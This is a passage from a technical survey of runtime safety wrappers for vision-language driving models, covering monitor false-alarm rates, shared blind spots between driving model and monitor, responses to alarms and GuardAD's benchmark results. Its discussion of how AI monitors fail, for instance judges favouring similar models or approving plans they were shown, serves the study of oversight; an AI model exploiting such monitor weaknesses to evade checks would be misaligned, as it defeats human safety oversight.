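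In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a printed stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the main way the driving models described earlier fail. The median check took 46.9 s on a data-centre processor, so this version can only review recordings.

A monitor can also compare the driving model's trajectory with the model's explanation for it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this approach using plans by Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers first judged the explanations for 150 plans by hand and found a third unreliable, mostly because the explanations described something that wasn't in the scene. They then tested their monitors on the other 100 plans, nine of which were unsafe.

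Their best monitor gives a language model the planned waypoints and their position relative to the lane, because following a bend can look like swerving without the lane. This monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans with each of four language models as the judge. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe plans, depending on the judge. It flagged between 7 and 10 of 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous scenes.

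Speed depended largely on how much text the judge wrote. A small model that reasoned at length before answering took 30.5 s, while Jev 1.14, which returns only a probability for each possible answer, took 0.10 s. Jev also raised the most false alarms, with 38.

### LSRE: training a small classifier on the large model's judgments

Another way to save time is to use the large model only during development. *LSRE*, by Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), converts its judgments into a small classifier in four steps:

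1. A world model, a network that learns how scenes change over time, compresses the camera images in each frame into a short list of numbers, z.
2. A vision-language model labels every tenth frame of the training drives as safe or risky, and the nine frames that follow get the same label.
3. A small classifier learns a score g(z) that is positive for safe frames and negative for risky ones.
4. In the car, the world model also predicts the next 50 frames, or five seconds, and the classifier scores each of them.

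The sum of these scores, with later frames counting less if the designer wishes, is

V = g(z_t) + γ g(z_{t+1}) + … + γ⁵⁰ g(z_{t+50}),

where γ is at most 1. A negative V warns of a risk that is still developing.

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE in CARLA on three social rules: yielding to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, following a temporary layout through roadworks, and stopping for a school bus. For each rule, they built one set of scenes with ample training data and another that looked different and had only ten training clips. They compared LSRE with GPT-5-mini, a large model that judged every frame.

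| | Accuracy | Risky frames caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ample training data, LSRE | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Ample training data, GPT-5-mini | 94.1% | 90.4% |
| Ten clips per rule, LSRE | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Ten clips per rule, GPT-5-mini | 84.8% | 89.7% |

LSRE took 9.4 ms per frame, which is fast enough for a car. GPT-5-mini took 2.9 s, but that time includes network delays because it ran in the cloud.

In the scenes with ample training data, LSRE caught more events than GPT-5-mini but also raised more false alarms. The published accuracies imply that LSRE flagged about 25% of the safe frames in the emergency-vehicle scenes, 15% at roadworks and 6% near school buses. GPT-5-mini stayed below 2% in all three. Some of LSRE's extra flags may be useful early warnings, since it flagged events 2.5 s before their marked start on average, and flags raised just before the start count as false alarms.

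During 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the classifier alone flagged 8.29% of frames. A filter with two thresholds reduced this to 0.98%. The filter turns the alarm on when the score falls below the lower threshold and off only when the score rises above the higher one, so small fluctuations around one value don't repeatedly switch the alarm on and off.

LSRE loses much of the advantage of using a second model, because its classifier covers only the kinds of risk in its training data. It would need new clips and labels to handle a lorry carrying traffic lights. Its alarms also had no effect on how the simulated car drove.

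Brusnicki and colleagues kept a full vision-language model but trained it to answer directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on about 4,000 real road images, which another model had labelled and people had checked. The share of anomalies it caught rose from 48% to 91%, and the time per image fell from 1.74 s to 0.08 s because the answer shrank from about 105 tokens to two. This is the strongest detection result on real images discussed here, although the model detects unusual scenes rather than unsafe driving.

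### How often the car would react for nothing

A monitor that checks the road once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it raises 18 false alarms an hour. Few passengers would accept a car that braked or handed over control that often.

The rates measured so far are much higher:

| Monitor | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms an hour at one check a second |
|---|---|---|
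| Runwal and colleagues, BF16 on video | 46.7% | 1,680 |
| Adejumo and colleagues, two stages | 12.0% | 432 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, fine-tuned | about 3.2% | about 115 |
| Invented example | 0.5% | 18 |
| One false alarm in ten hours | 0.0028% | 0.1 |

The measured false-alarm rates come from test sets with many unusual or hazardous scenes, so rates in routine driving could differ. But even the lowest would have to fall about a thousandfold to reach one false alarm in ten hours. LSRE's 0.98% does come from routine driving, but it applies to ten frames a second, so about 350 frames would be flagged an hour. If each alarm lasted one second, there would be about 35 alarms an hour.

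A builder can require two flags in a row before the wrapper reacts. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.0025%, or about one false alarm in 11 hours. But errors tend to persist, as they do in GuardAD's four-step window. If every false flag has an even chance of repeating at the next check, the car still reacts to false alarms four or five times an hour. Yu and colleagues tried this rule with one of their judges, using plans made a tenth of a second apart. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of inconsistent plans that the monitor caught fell from 88% to 60%.

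To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises false alarms less than once in ten hours, testers need about 30 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm.

### When both models miss the same hazard

A monitor prevents an accident only if it catches a hazard that the driving model handles wrongly. The share of hazards that get past both is

P(driving model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the driving model fails).

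Suppose that the driving model fails on 2% of hazards and the monitor catches 90% of all hazards. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses a tenth of the driving model's failures, and 0.2% of hazards get past both. If the monitor catches only 60% of the cases that the driving model gets wrong, 0.8% get past both, which is four times as many. With 10,000 hazards, the numbers are:

| | Driving model fails | Driving model copes | All hazards |
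|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Monitor catches, independent errors | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Monitor catches, shared blind spots | 120 | 8,880 | 9,000 |

Both monitors catch 90% overall, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. A monitor could miss all 200 of the driving model's failures and still reach 90% by catching 9,000 of the other 9,800. The catches in the middle column prevent nothing, and if the monitor judges only the scene, they cause needless interventions.

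#### Evidence that models share errors

Most of the evidence that different models make similar errors comes from text tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

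There is less evidence from driving, but it fits this pattern. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), models correctly answered 78% to 89% of questions about visible objects and road layout. All of them did worse on questions about hazards, and two small ones scored 34% and 38%. A monitor with this weakness would do poorly at judging hazards, just as the driving model does. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a test on road scenes in Bangladesh, includes a harmless scene in which all three models reported a hazard. Agreement among several monitors is therefore weak evidence that an alarm is justified.

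None of these studies measures how often a monitor misses a hazard that a driving model has already mishandled. General measures of similarity can also make the problem look small. Goel and colleagues describe error consistency, which is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. In the example with shared blind spots, c_obs is 0.896 and c_exp is 0.884, so κ is only 0.10. That looks close to independence, yet four times as many hazards get past both models.

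#### Measuring the rate that matters

To measure the conditional rate, testers can run the driving model on a large set of hazards, keep every case in which its plan was unsafe, and count the monitor's alarms on those cases. They should also run the monitor on the cases that the driving model handled safely. A lower catch rate on the failures than on the other cases is a sign that the two models share blind spots, and alarms on the safe plans show how often the wrapper would interfere.

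The number of failures limits how precisely testers can measure the catch rate. With 100 failures and a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the driving model fails on 2% of hazards, testers need about 5,000 hazards to find 100 failures. They should also report the rate for each type of hazard, because an average can hide a type that both models always miss.

The seven out of nine reported by Yu and colleagues is a conditional rate of this kind, but with so few cases the true value could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. It also excludes eight unsafe plans with unreliable explanations, which the researchers did not test the monitor on. Comparing explanation with trajectory is most likely to fail in those cases. For example, if the driving model overlooks a pedestrian, its explanation and trajectory can still agree.

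The test hazards must also be of different kinds from those used to develop the monitor. The fine-tuned first stage of Adejumo and colleagues' monitor reached 93.6% accuracy on new clips of familiar scenarios but only about 73% on unfamiliar scenarios.

#### Making the two models more independent

Choosing a model from another company only partly reduces shared errors. In a larger comparison of 349 models, Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a company raises agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raises it by about 8. Two models of average accuracy that share neither still agree about 40% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

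Models with different names can also share an origin. Cosmos-Reason1-7B and the model fine-tuned by Brusnicki and colleagues both started from Qwen2.5-VL, so they may have inherited the same weaknesses. A builder should trace where each model's starting weights and training labels came from. The source of the labels matters in a system like LSRE because the classifier can learn the mistakes of the model that supplied them.

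The order in which the monitor receives information may also matter. Adejumo and colleagues asked several models what a car should do, first with the outcome hidden and then with the full clip. InternVL3.5's correct answers rose from 22 to 39 out of 72 when it could see what the car did, while the other models' results changed little. The researchers call this comparison only suggestive, but it is a good reason to get the monitor's own judgment before showing it the driving model's plan, since a monitor influenced by the plan may approve a bad one.

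Different sensors and methods probably add more independence, since two models that share a camera also share its blind spots. If a radar or laser scanner with a simple distance check covers nearby road users, the second model can focus on hazards that distance checks can't recognise, such as an officer's signal or a fire hose across the road.

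## Choosing what happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the wrapper then does something safer than the driving model proposed. The wrapper can force a stop, remove the forbidden manoeuvres and take the best one left, query the driving model again, or hand control to a fallback controller. It can also cap steering and throttle at all times, not just after an alarm. If the alarm is false, querying the model again usually does less harm than an emergency stop.

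### Three responses to the same alarm

Zhang and colleagues compared three responses to an alarm in GuardAD. They kept its monitor, changed only the last step, and tested each version with the DriveLM driving model on recorded accident cases. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, separately judged which answers would end in an accident. GPT-4o also graded the quality of the answers to produce the task score.

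| Response to a violation | Accident rate, GPT-4o | Accident rate, Qwen-3 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.13% | 81.28% | 42.42 |
| Force a conservative action, such as stopping | 28.74% | 30.17% | 38.16 |
| Remove forbidden manoeuvres and take the best one left | 40.26% | 46.52% | 51.24 |
| Ask again, with the violated rule in the prompt | 35.61% | 32.80% | 52.21 |

Forcing a conservative action prevented the most accidents, but it was the only response that lowered the task score. Every case in this test was an accident, so stopping was probably right more often than it would be on an ordinary drive. The drop in task score is likely to be larger in routine traffic, which the comparison did not include.

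The forced-stop result also roughly indicates how good the alarms are. If stopping always prevented the accident, the remaining 28.74% would be cases in which the monitor raised no alarm, so no response to these alarms could achieve a reduction of more than about 35 percentage points. Asking again achieved 81% of that maximum, and filtering achieved 67%.

Filtering chooses the manoeuvre that the driving model scored highest among those the rule allows. For example, the model might give 0.70 to "keep going", 0.20 to "turn left", 0.07 to "slow down" and 0.03 to "stop" as a cyclist approaches. If the rule allows only slowing or stopping, the wrapper chooses "slow down". This takes almost no time, and the result always satisfies the rule. But the scores come from a model that has just misjudged the cyclist, so its higher score for slowing is weak evidence that slowing is safer than stopping.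 That may be why filtering prevented fewer accidents than asking again. Filtering also needs a default action for cases in which the rules forbid everything, and it can't be used with a model that returns only a sentence, without scores.

When GuardAD prompts the driving model again, the model can use the rest of the scene to choose how to comply with the rule, which probably explains the higher task score.

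Zhang and colleagues don't describe any check of the revised answer, so GuardAD as described will accept it even if the driving model repeats "keep going". A builder should run the violation test again on the revised answer, and force a stop or filter the manoeuvres if the answer fails. The second test should be quick, since the wrapper already has the predicates.

### How far the car travels while the model answers again

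With GuardAD, the average time per answer rose from 1.36 s to 1.77 s for DriveLM, and from 2.75 s to 3.54 s for another driving model, Dolphins. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.7 m in the extra 0.41 s and 11 m in the extra 0.79 s.

These averages understate the delay after an alarm, because GuardAD queries the model again only when it finds a violation. The other cases add little time and lower the average. If a second answer takes as long as the first, an average increase of 0.41 s means that DriveLM answered twice in at most about 30% of cases. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h before it has an answer.

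| | DriveLM | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 1.36 s, 19 m | 2.75 s, 38 m |
| GuardAD, average over all cases | 1.77 s, 25 m | 3.54 s, 49 m |
| Two full answers, after an alarm | 2.72 s, 38 m | 5.50 s, 76 m |

The last row leaves out the time GPT-4o needs to write the correction. With a response time of 2.72 s instead of 1.77 s, the safe distance in the earlier RSS example grows from 53 m to 76 m.

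The measurements also come from a server with eight data-centre graphics processors. A car's computer would probably be slower, and it would need a network connection to GPT-4o or a local replacement. A table of prepared sentences might be enough, since the number of rules is limited, but the four generators that Zhang and colleagues compared were all large models.

### Braking, retrying and driving around

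Stopping can prevent a collision but leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measures this trade-off with a wrapper that checks planned trajectories against fixed rules. When the wrapper rejects all the planner's trajectories, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre from a list of 15, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. Software turns the chosen manoeuvre into trajectories, and the wrapper checks them against the same rules before the car moves.

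The main tests use this wrapper with SparseDriveV2, a planner that isn't a language model, on CARLA routes with and without unusual events. The last three rows of the table use the improved scene information.

| Response to a rejected plan | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Brake | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Brake, with improved scene information | 0.050 | 74.0% |
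| Choose a recovery manoeuvre, up to three tries with the same prompt | 0.125 | 77.3% |
| The same, with the reasons for each rejection in the next prompt | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Braking cut collisions by almost four-fifths but slightly lowered the route success rate. Improving the scene information added missed road users and removed false detections, which reduced both collisions and needless stops. This raised the success rate more than any change to the response did. A builder with too many blocked routes should look at the monitor before changing the response.

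Giving the reasons for a rejection raised the success rate by 6 points over the same number of plain retries, which supports including the violated rule, as GuardAD does. It also led to slightly more collisions. Both kinds of retry led to more than twice as many collisions as braking alone, because a car that drives around an obstacle can hit something that a stopped car would not.

*AutoAgent0* also fills the gap in GuardAD, since a recovery manoeuvre reaches the car's controls only if it passes the rules. Checking one trajectory typically took 12 ms, so time is no reason to skip the check. The exception is when all attempts fail and the car brakes without checking that braking against the rules.

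The simulator paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, so the results don't show that the method works in moving traffic. With the default model, a request typically took 4.7 s, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 65 m in that time. This kind of recovery therefore suits a car that has already stopped or is moving very slowly.

Waiting can be the right choice even when the car is blocked, because it gives the wrapper time to correct a mistake, provided that it keeps reassessing the scene. In one run, GPT-6 Astra misjudged how a blocking vehicle was moving, but it braked and waited. Later images showed that the vehicle was stationary, and the car passed it on the right. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, kept changing manoeuvres while misreading the same kind of blockage, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout.

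### Braking too often

An emergency response to a crude alarm can make driving worse. When Li and colleagues tested a time-to-collision brake, the driving score fell by about a third, and the share of the route distance that the car completed fell from 44.9% to 33.7%. The infraction score, where 1 means no violations, also fell from 0.754 to 0.658, so the car made less progress without becoming safer.

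Braking hard after each alarm can make a car stop and start repeatedly as it approaches a queue at a red light. At 20 km/h, the alarm fires when the car is 11 m behind the last car in the queue. Braking at 8 m/s² stops it within 2 m, leaving a gap of about 9 m. If it then pulls away at 2 m/s², the alarm fires again after less than 3 m, at only 12 km/h. An ordinary driver would brake gently once, at about 1.5 m/s², over the original 11 m.

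A better trigger is the required deceleration, which for a stationary obstacle at distance s is v²/(2s). The wrapper might first subtract from s the distance the car travels during the wrapper's response time, then brake hard only if the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², and otherwise leave the driving model in control. In the queue, the required deceleration is 1.4 m/s² when the 2 s alarm fires, so this wrapper would not intervene yet.

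*AutoAgent0* also tested braking based on RSS around the same planner. On 160 routes, it raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. The comparison probably understates what RSS can do, because the competing methods could replace the planner's trajectory only if their own scored higher, and the score rewards progress as well as safety. An emergency brake shouldn't have to beat the plan on a score that includes progress. In one run with animals crossing the road, RSS requested braking, but the original plan had the higher score and the car hit the animals.

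### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping a robot partway through a task can be unsafe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, interrupted robot arms partway through forbidden tasks. One method for suppressing such tasks cut their completion from 99.7% to 11.7% but raised incidents such as dropped objects from 12.1% to 27.5%. The researchers instead trained the robot to keep holding the object. They first ran a scripted hold from the states in which an interruption might happen, and used this training only for tasks where holding caused no harm.

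This is built-in safety, but the preliminary test also applies to a wrapper. A builder can start the planned stop from many points on the car's routes and see how each stop ends. Stopping on a level crossing, in a live motorway lane or in front of an ambulance creates a new hazard.

How hard the car should brake also depends on the traffic behind it. Suppose the car and one following 10 m behind are both travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind reacts after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 18 m more to stop than the front car does, so they collide. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 6 m and they don't. The gentler stop takes 24 m instead of 12 m, so the wrapper can choose it only if there is room ahead.

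### Handing over to a fallback controller

A fallback controller has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. It also describes a common switching rule that shrinks the set of recoverable states to allow for how far the system can move before the next check.

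Suppose the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² and the car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle. The car needs 16 m to stop, so at 15 m the fallback can no longer prevent a collision. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the driving model might accelerate the car at 2 m/s² between checks, the fallback has to take over at about 18 m. If the monitor checks only when DriveLM gives a new answer, every 1.36 s, the fallback has to take over at 44 m. The monitor should therefore run at its own fast rate, independently of DriveLM.

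For moving obstacles, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes the entire region the car could soon reach. The fallback takes over when this region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

The wrapper can also store a safe trajectory and switch to it after an alarm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that do this with the most recently computed safe trajectory, so they don't need a fallback controller verified in advance. On a road, the wrapper would have to keep checking the stored trajectory, because a pedestrian can step into it after the wrapper has approved it.

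A wrapper can also have two fallbacks. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) places a fallback that pursues a goal ahead of one that only avoids collisions, and gives each its own safety margin. On a motorway, the wrapper might first try to reach the hard shoulder, and brake in the lane only if the car could no longer get there.

#### Giving control back

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the driving software gets control back once the system is safe and stable. As with LSRE's two alarm thresholds, the conditions for switching to the fallback and switching back should differ, so that the two controllers don't alternate several times a second. A wrapper could require a larger gap to return control than it does to take control, and a minimum time under the fallback.

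After an alarm, Li and colleagues withhold control from the driving model for at least 20 simulation steps, or about 1 s, then return it as soon as the alarm condition clears. Their direction monitor checks the planned turn only before the car enters a junction, and the condition counts as satisfied once the car is inside. Taken literally, the rule could therefore return control to the driving model in the middle of a turn the model had misread. The alarm never fired in the logged runs, so the study doesn't show how the car would behave.

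The fallback in that study also had a detailed map and the exact positions of all other road users, which no real car has. If a real fallback uses the same cameras as the driving model, it may fail in the same situations.

#### Keeping the trip possible

A fallback can keep the car safe at every moment and still make it fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faulty route commands into a simple highway simulator. The faults made the car skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or take routes that exceeded its travel budget. With a Simplex wrapper that checked only driving safety, the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no wrapper.

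A monitor that also predicted whether the rest of the mission was still possible raised this to 73%, with about five fallback actions per run. One collision-avoidance method intervened about 50 times per run and completed only 40%, so frequent interventions don't show that a wrapper is helping. Tsai and Hariri chose faults that a pure collision check can't detect, which favours their monitor, but a driving wrapper has the same problem if its fallback doesn't take the route into account.

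### Changing the input before anything goes wrong

A wrapper can also intervene without an alarm by giving the driving model better information. Li and colleagues' Causal Scene Narration software does this at every step by rewriting LMDrive's text input. It considers at most three vehicles and two pedestrians, up to 50 m ahead and 15 m to either side, and adds as many of them as fit in the model's short text input.

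Each detail of the scene gets a linking word that shows how it relates to the planned manoeuvre. "But" introduces an obstacle in the path, as in "turn left, but a stopped car is ahead". "Before" introduces someone who will cross the path, so that the car yields first. "Because" introduces background, such as a wet road as the reason to slow down. A separate line lists the car's speed, the road layout, the traffic light and nearby road users.

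The tests covered 16 routes in eight simulated towns, with five repetitions of each. Twelve of the routes were at night, in rain or in dense fog.

| Input text | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.54 | 48.3% | 0.729 |
| With added facts | 38.71 | 48.7% | 0.828 |
| With the same facts and linking words | 42.67 | 56.5% | 0.787 |

The facts account for about 61% of the total gain. They reduced infractions without getting the car any further, while the linking words helped it complete more of the route with slightly more infractions. For a builder who cares only about infractions, the plain list looks at least as good. The linking words improved the score on five of the 16 routes and lowered it on seven, and the 95% interval for their share of the gain runs from 7% to 71%.

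The facts came from privileged simulator data, but the score stayed above 42 when the researchers added distance errors of up to 5 m and speed errors of up to 30%, and randomly deleted a fifth of the road users. A real detector, however, tends to miss people who are poorly lit, distant or half hidden rather than missing them at random, and the driving model may miss the same people.

### Fixed limits that cut off a swerve

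Li and colleagues' wrapper applies fixed limits of 0.8 to the steering command and 0.9 to the throttle at every step. On the version of LMDrive with rewritten text and extra training, these limits were the only active part of the wrapper, and they lowered the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74, apparently by cutting swerves short.

If a swerve needs full steering, a limit of 0.8 shortens the sideways movement by roughly a fifth, for example from 2.0 m to 1.6 m, which may not be enough to clear a pedestrian. Without the rewritten text, the model rarely steered that hard, and the same wrapper changed the score only from 32.49 to 33.17.

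The limits could plausibly have caused the drop, but the researchers didn't test this by repeating the runs without them. The drop itself is also uncertain. The researchers treat two results as clearly different when their 95% intervals don't overlap, but these intervals overlap slightly (36.7 to 44.2 without the wrapper and 34.4 to 37.1 with it).

A fixed steering limit is a questionable design because it has no effect in gentle driving and takes effect in an emergency, when the car most needs to steer. It also doesn't vary with speed, although full steering is harmless when parking and dangerous on a motorway. A limit on sideways acceleration, like the friction limit in the section on numerical checks, would work better. With either limit, the wrapper should log every command it changes, because a count of alarms won't include these changes.

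### A procedure for choosing

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system. A builder can also design the response separately for each type of alarm, working through these steps before the car goes on the road.

1. Compare the time left with the slowest likely response, not the average one. Suppose a stationary object becomes visible 50 m ahead at 50 km/h. With braking at 8 m/s², the car must begin to brake within 2.73 s. Two answers from DriveLM take 2.72 s, so anything closer leaves no time to ask again first.
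2. Match the strength of the response to the confidence in the alarm. When the alarm is doubtful, gentle braking is a cheap way to gain time. One second at 2 m/s² slows the car from 50 to 43 km/h and leaves it with 4 m more room for a full stop. If the next few frames show nothing, the passengers have lost very little.
3. Check whether stopping is dangerous, using the car's location and the distance to the vehicle behind. If it is, the wrapper needs a fallback that can do something else, such as clear the junction or reach the hard shoulder.

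The steps lead to these starting points:

| Time to ask again? | Confidence in the alarm | If stopping is safe | If stopping is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | Brake as hard as the distance requires | Hand over to a fallback that can leave the danger area |
| No | Low | Brake gently and check the next frame | Ease off the throttle and prepare the fallback |
| Yes | High | Ask again with the violated rule, or filter if the model gives scores | Ask again, and rule out stopping here |
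| Yes | Low | Let the car continue and gather evidence | Let the car continue and gather evidence |

The wrapper has to repeat the choice at every check, because a doubtful alarm can become certain and the time left shrinks. It should have the fallback ready while it waits for the model's second answer. If that answer is late or breaks a rule again, the car brakes or hands over control without asking the model a third time. If the car can't avoid both the hazard ahead and the traffic behind, the wrapper should brake to reduce the speed of the worse collision, which will usually be the one with a pedestrian.

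## Testing on recorded accidents and routine driving questions

The easiest way to test a wrapper is to give a driving model recorded scenes, with and without the wrapper, and grade its answers. Zhang, Yue and colleagues tested GuardAD this way on three driving models, alongside three competing wrappers. GuardAD lowered the accident rate on recorded accidents by an average of 32 percentage points and raised the models' scores on routine driving questions by about 3 points. The reduction in accidents is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The higher scores on routine questions give very little evidence about whether a wrapped car would brake for no reason.

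### What VRU-Accident contains

The accident cases come from *VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025), which collects 1,000 dashcam clips of accidents and near-accidents involving vulnerable road users. Pedestrians appear in 730 clips and cyclists in 270. Most clips show cities in daylight, with only 127 filmed at night and six on highways.

Each clip has six multiple-choice questions. Three are about the weather and light, the surroundings, and the road layout. The other three are about the type of accident, its cause, and what could have prevented it. Human experts wrote the correct answers, software generated three plausible wrong ones for each, and experts checked the results. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, so guessing would give 25%.

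Human experts scored 94.7%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 66.9%. It scored 78.5% on questions about surroundings but only 54.6% on questions about causes. One small model scored 21.3% on causes, which is worse than guessing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern on another set of questions, with models recognising the conditions in a scene more reliably than how or why an incident happened.

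In a second task, the model describes the whole clip, and software compares the description with a reference text. In one example, Qwen2-VL, the best open model on this task, left out details of the collision and misstated the direction in which the pedestrian was crossing. Scores based on shared words drop only slightly when a description says "left" instead of "right", although a driver who swerved on that information could hit the pedestrian.

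A model might also answer some of the multiple-choice questions without using the video. In the prevention questions, the 1,000 correct answers use 211 different phrases, so each phrase appears almost five times on average, compared with at most 1.6 times for the wrong answers. A model trained on part of the set could learn that familiar phrases tend to be correct. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) audits VRU-Accident and similar benchmarks for answers that don't depend on the video.

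### How a sentence becomes an "accident"

None of the six questions in VRU-Accident asks what the car should do next, though the prevention question comes closest. The benchmark also has no accident rate, so Zhang, Yue and colleagues added one for their own test. The driving model answers in text, and a language model judges whether that answer would result in an accident. The main text of their paper defines the measure in one sentence and gives the details in an appendix.

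Any such judge has to assume things that the answer leaves out. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 12 m ahead, the car is doing 30 km/h, and the driving model answers "slow down", which does not specify how hard to brake. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 8.7 m. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

The delay also matters. With the DriveLM model, GuardAD takes an average of 1.77 s per answer. By then the car has travelled almost 15 m and reached the pedestrian, but an evaluation based only on the answer's wording would still count "stop" as safe.

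The clips include the collision, so a fair test has to end the driving model's view before the impact, while the car can still avoid it. In some clips, another vehicle may have hit the pedestrian, since Kim and colleagues found that models often confused the camera car with surrounding vehicles when choosing the type of accident. No decision by the camera car would prevent those accidents, so they would keep the accident rate above zero even with a perfect wrapper. Testers should remove such clips or report them separately.

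### GuardAD's results on three driving models

The table gives the accident rate in percent, first as judged by GPT-4o, then by Qwen-3. EM-VLM4AD is a lightweight model that answers driving questions.

| Wrapper | DriveLM | Dolphins | EM-VLM4AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.13 / 81.28 | 89.33 / 92.35 | 53.92 / 56.33 |
| RoboFactory | 59.00 / 75.95 | 86.49 / 91.84 | 52.83 / 55.82 |
| Code-as-Monitor | 62.70 / 74.01 | 85.92 / 84.71 | 53.81 / 55.75 |
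| SafeAuto | 56.14 / 61.89 | 67.17 / 75.55 | 50.01 / 52.78 |
| GuardAD | 35.61 / 32.80 | 32.50 / 41.44 | 43.05 / 49.09 |

The abstract of the GuardAD paper gives the reduction in accidents as "-32.07%". This is the average of three drops in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o: 28.52 for DriveLM, 56.83 for Dolphins and 10.87 for EM-VLM4AD. GuardAD removed 44% of DriveLM's accidents, 64% of Dolphins' and 20% of EM-VLM4AD's. The average greatly overstates the benefit for EM-VLM4AD.

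Dolphins had the highest accident rate of the three models without a wrapper and, according to GPT-4o, the lowest with GuardAD. EM-VLM4AD went from lowest to highest. One plausible explanation is that GuardAD queries the driving model again and relies on it to follow a correction, which a lightweight model like EM-VLM4AD may do less reliably. Testers could check this by counting how often each model's second answer satisfies the rule that its first answer broke.

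With GuardAD, about a third of the DriveLM and Dolphins cases were still judged to end in an accident, as were more than two-fifths of the EM-VLM4AD cases.

The two wrappers made for robots barely helped. On GPT-4o's verdicts, RoboFactory lowered the accident rate by an average of 3.0 points and Code-as-Monitor by 1.7, compared with 11.4 for SafeAuto. With EM-VLM4AD, Code-as-Monitor lowered the rate by 0.11 points, or about one clip in 1,000. With Dolphins, both were also slower than GuardAD, averaging 4.23 s per answer for RoboFactory and 3.88 s for Code-as-Monitor, compared with 3.54 s for GuardAD. As noted earlier, the comparison may be unfair to both robot wrappers.

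### Which accidents remain

Zhang, Yue and colleagues sorted the DriveLM model's accidents into four types, and the section on traffic rules gave the counts. They also report each type as a share of the accidents that remain with each wrapper, but these shares don't measure how well a wrapper prevents that type. SafeAuto left 617 accidents involving broken rules and GuardAD left 369, although the shares are similar (10.99% and 10.37%) because GuardAD also prevented many accidents of other types.

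| Type of failure | Share without a wrapper | Share with GuardAD | Accidents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken traffic rule | 21.8% | 10.4% | 1,026 of 1,395 |
| Another road user appears or moves abruptly | 20.5% | 12.7% | 865 of 1,316 |
| Unsafe choice by the driving model | 20.3% | 29.6% | 247 of 1,302 |
| Other | 37.4% | 47.3% | 715 of 2,400 |

The number of unsafe choices by the driving model fell from 1,302 to 1,055, but their share of the total grew. Of the remaining accidents, 77% fall under unsafe choices or "other", so better rules for lights and pedestrians could prevent less than a quarter. "Other" includes wrong predicates, ambiguous instructions and misread answers. Each needs a different fix, so a builder would have to split this category before deciding what to work on.

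With SafeAuto, accidents from unsafe choices rose slightly, from 1,302 to 1,363. This increase may come from how accidents are classified rather than from new accidents caused by SafeAuto. Each accident gets only one type, and rule violations take priority. If SafeAuto corrects a violation but the revised answer still leads to an accident, that accident moves into another category.

Totals also hide any accidents that a wrapper causes. A fall of 28.5 points could mean that the wrapper fixed 28.5% of the cases and spoiled none, or fixed 33.5% and spoiled 5%. To tell these apart, testers have to compare each clip's verdict with and without the wrapper, then examine every clip that went from safe to accident.

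### How far to trust the judges

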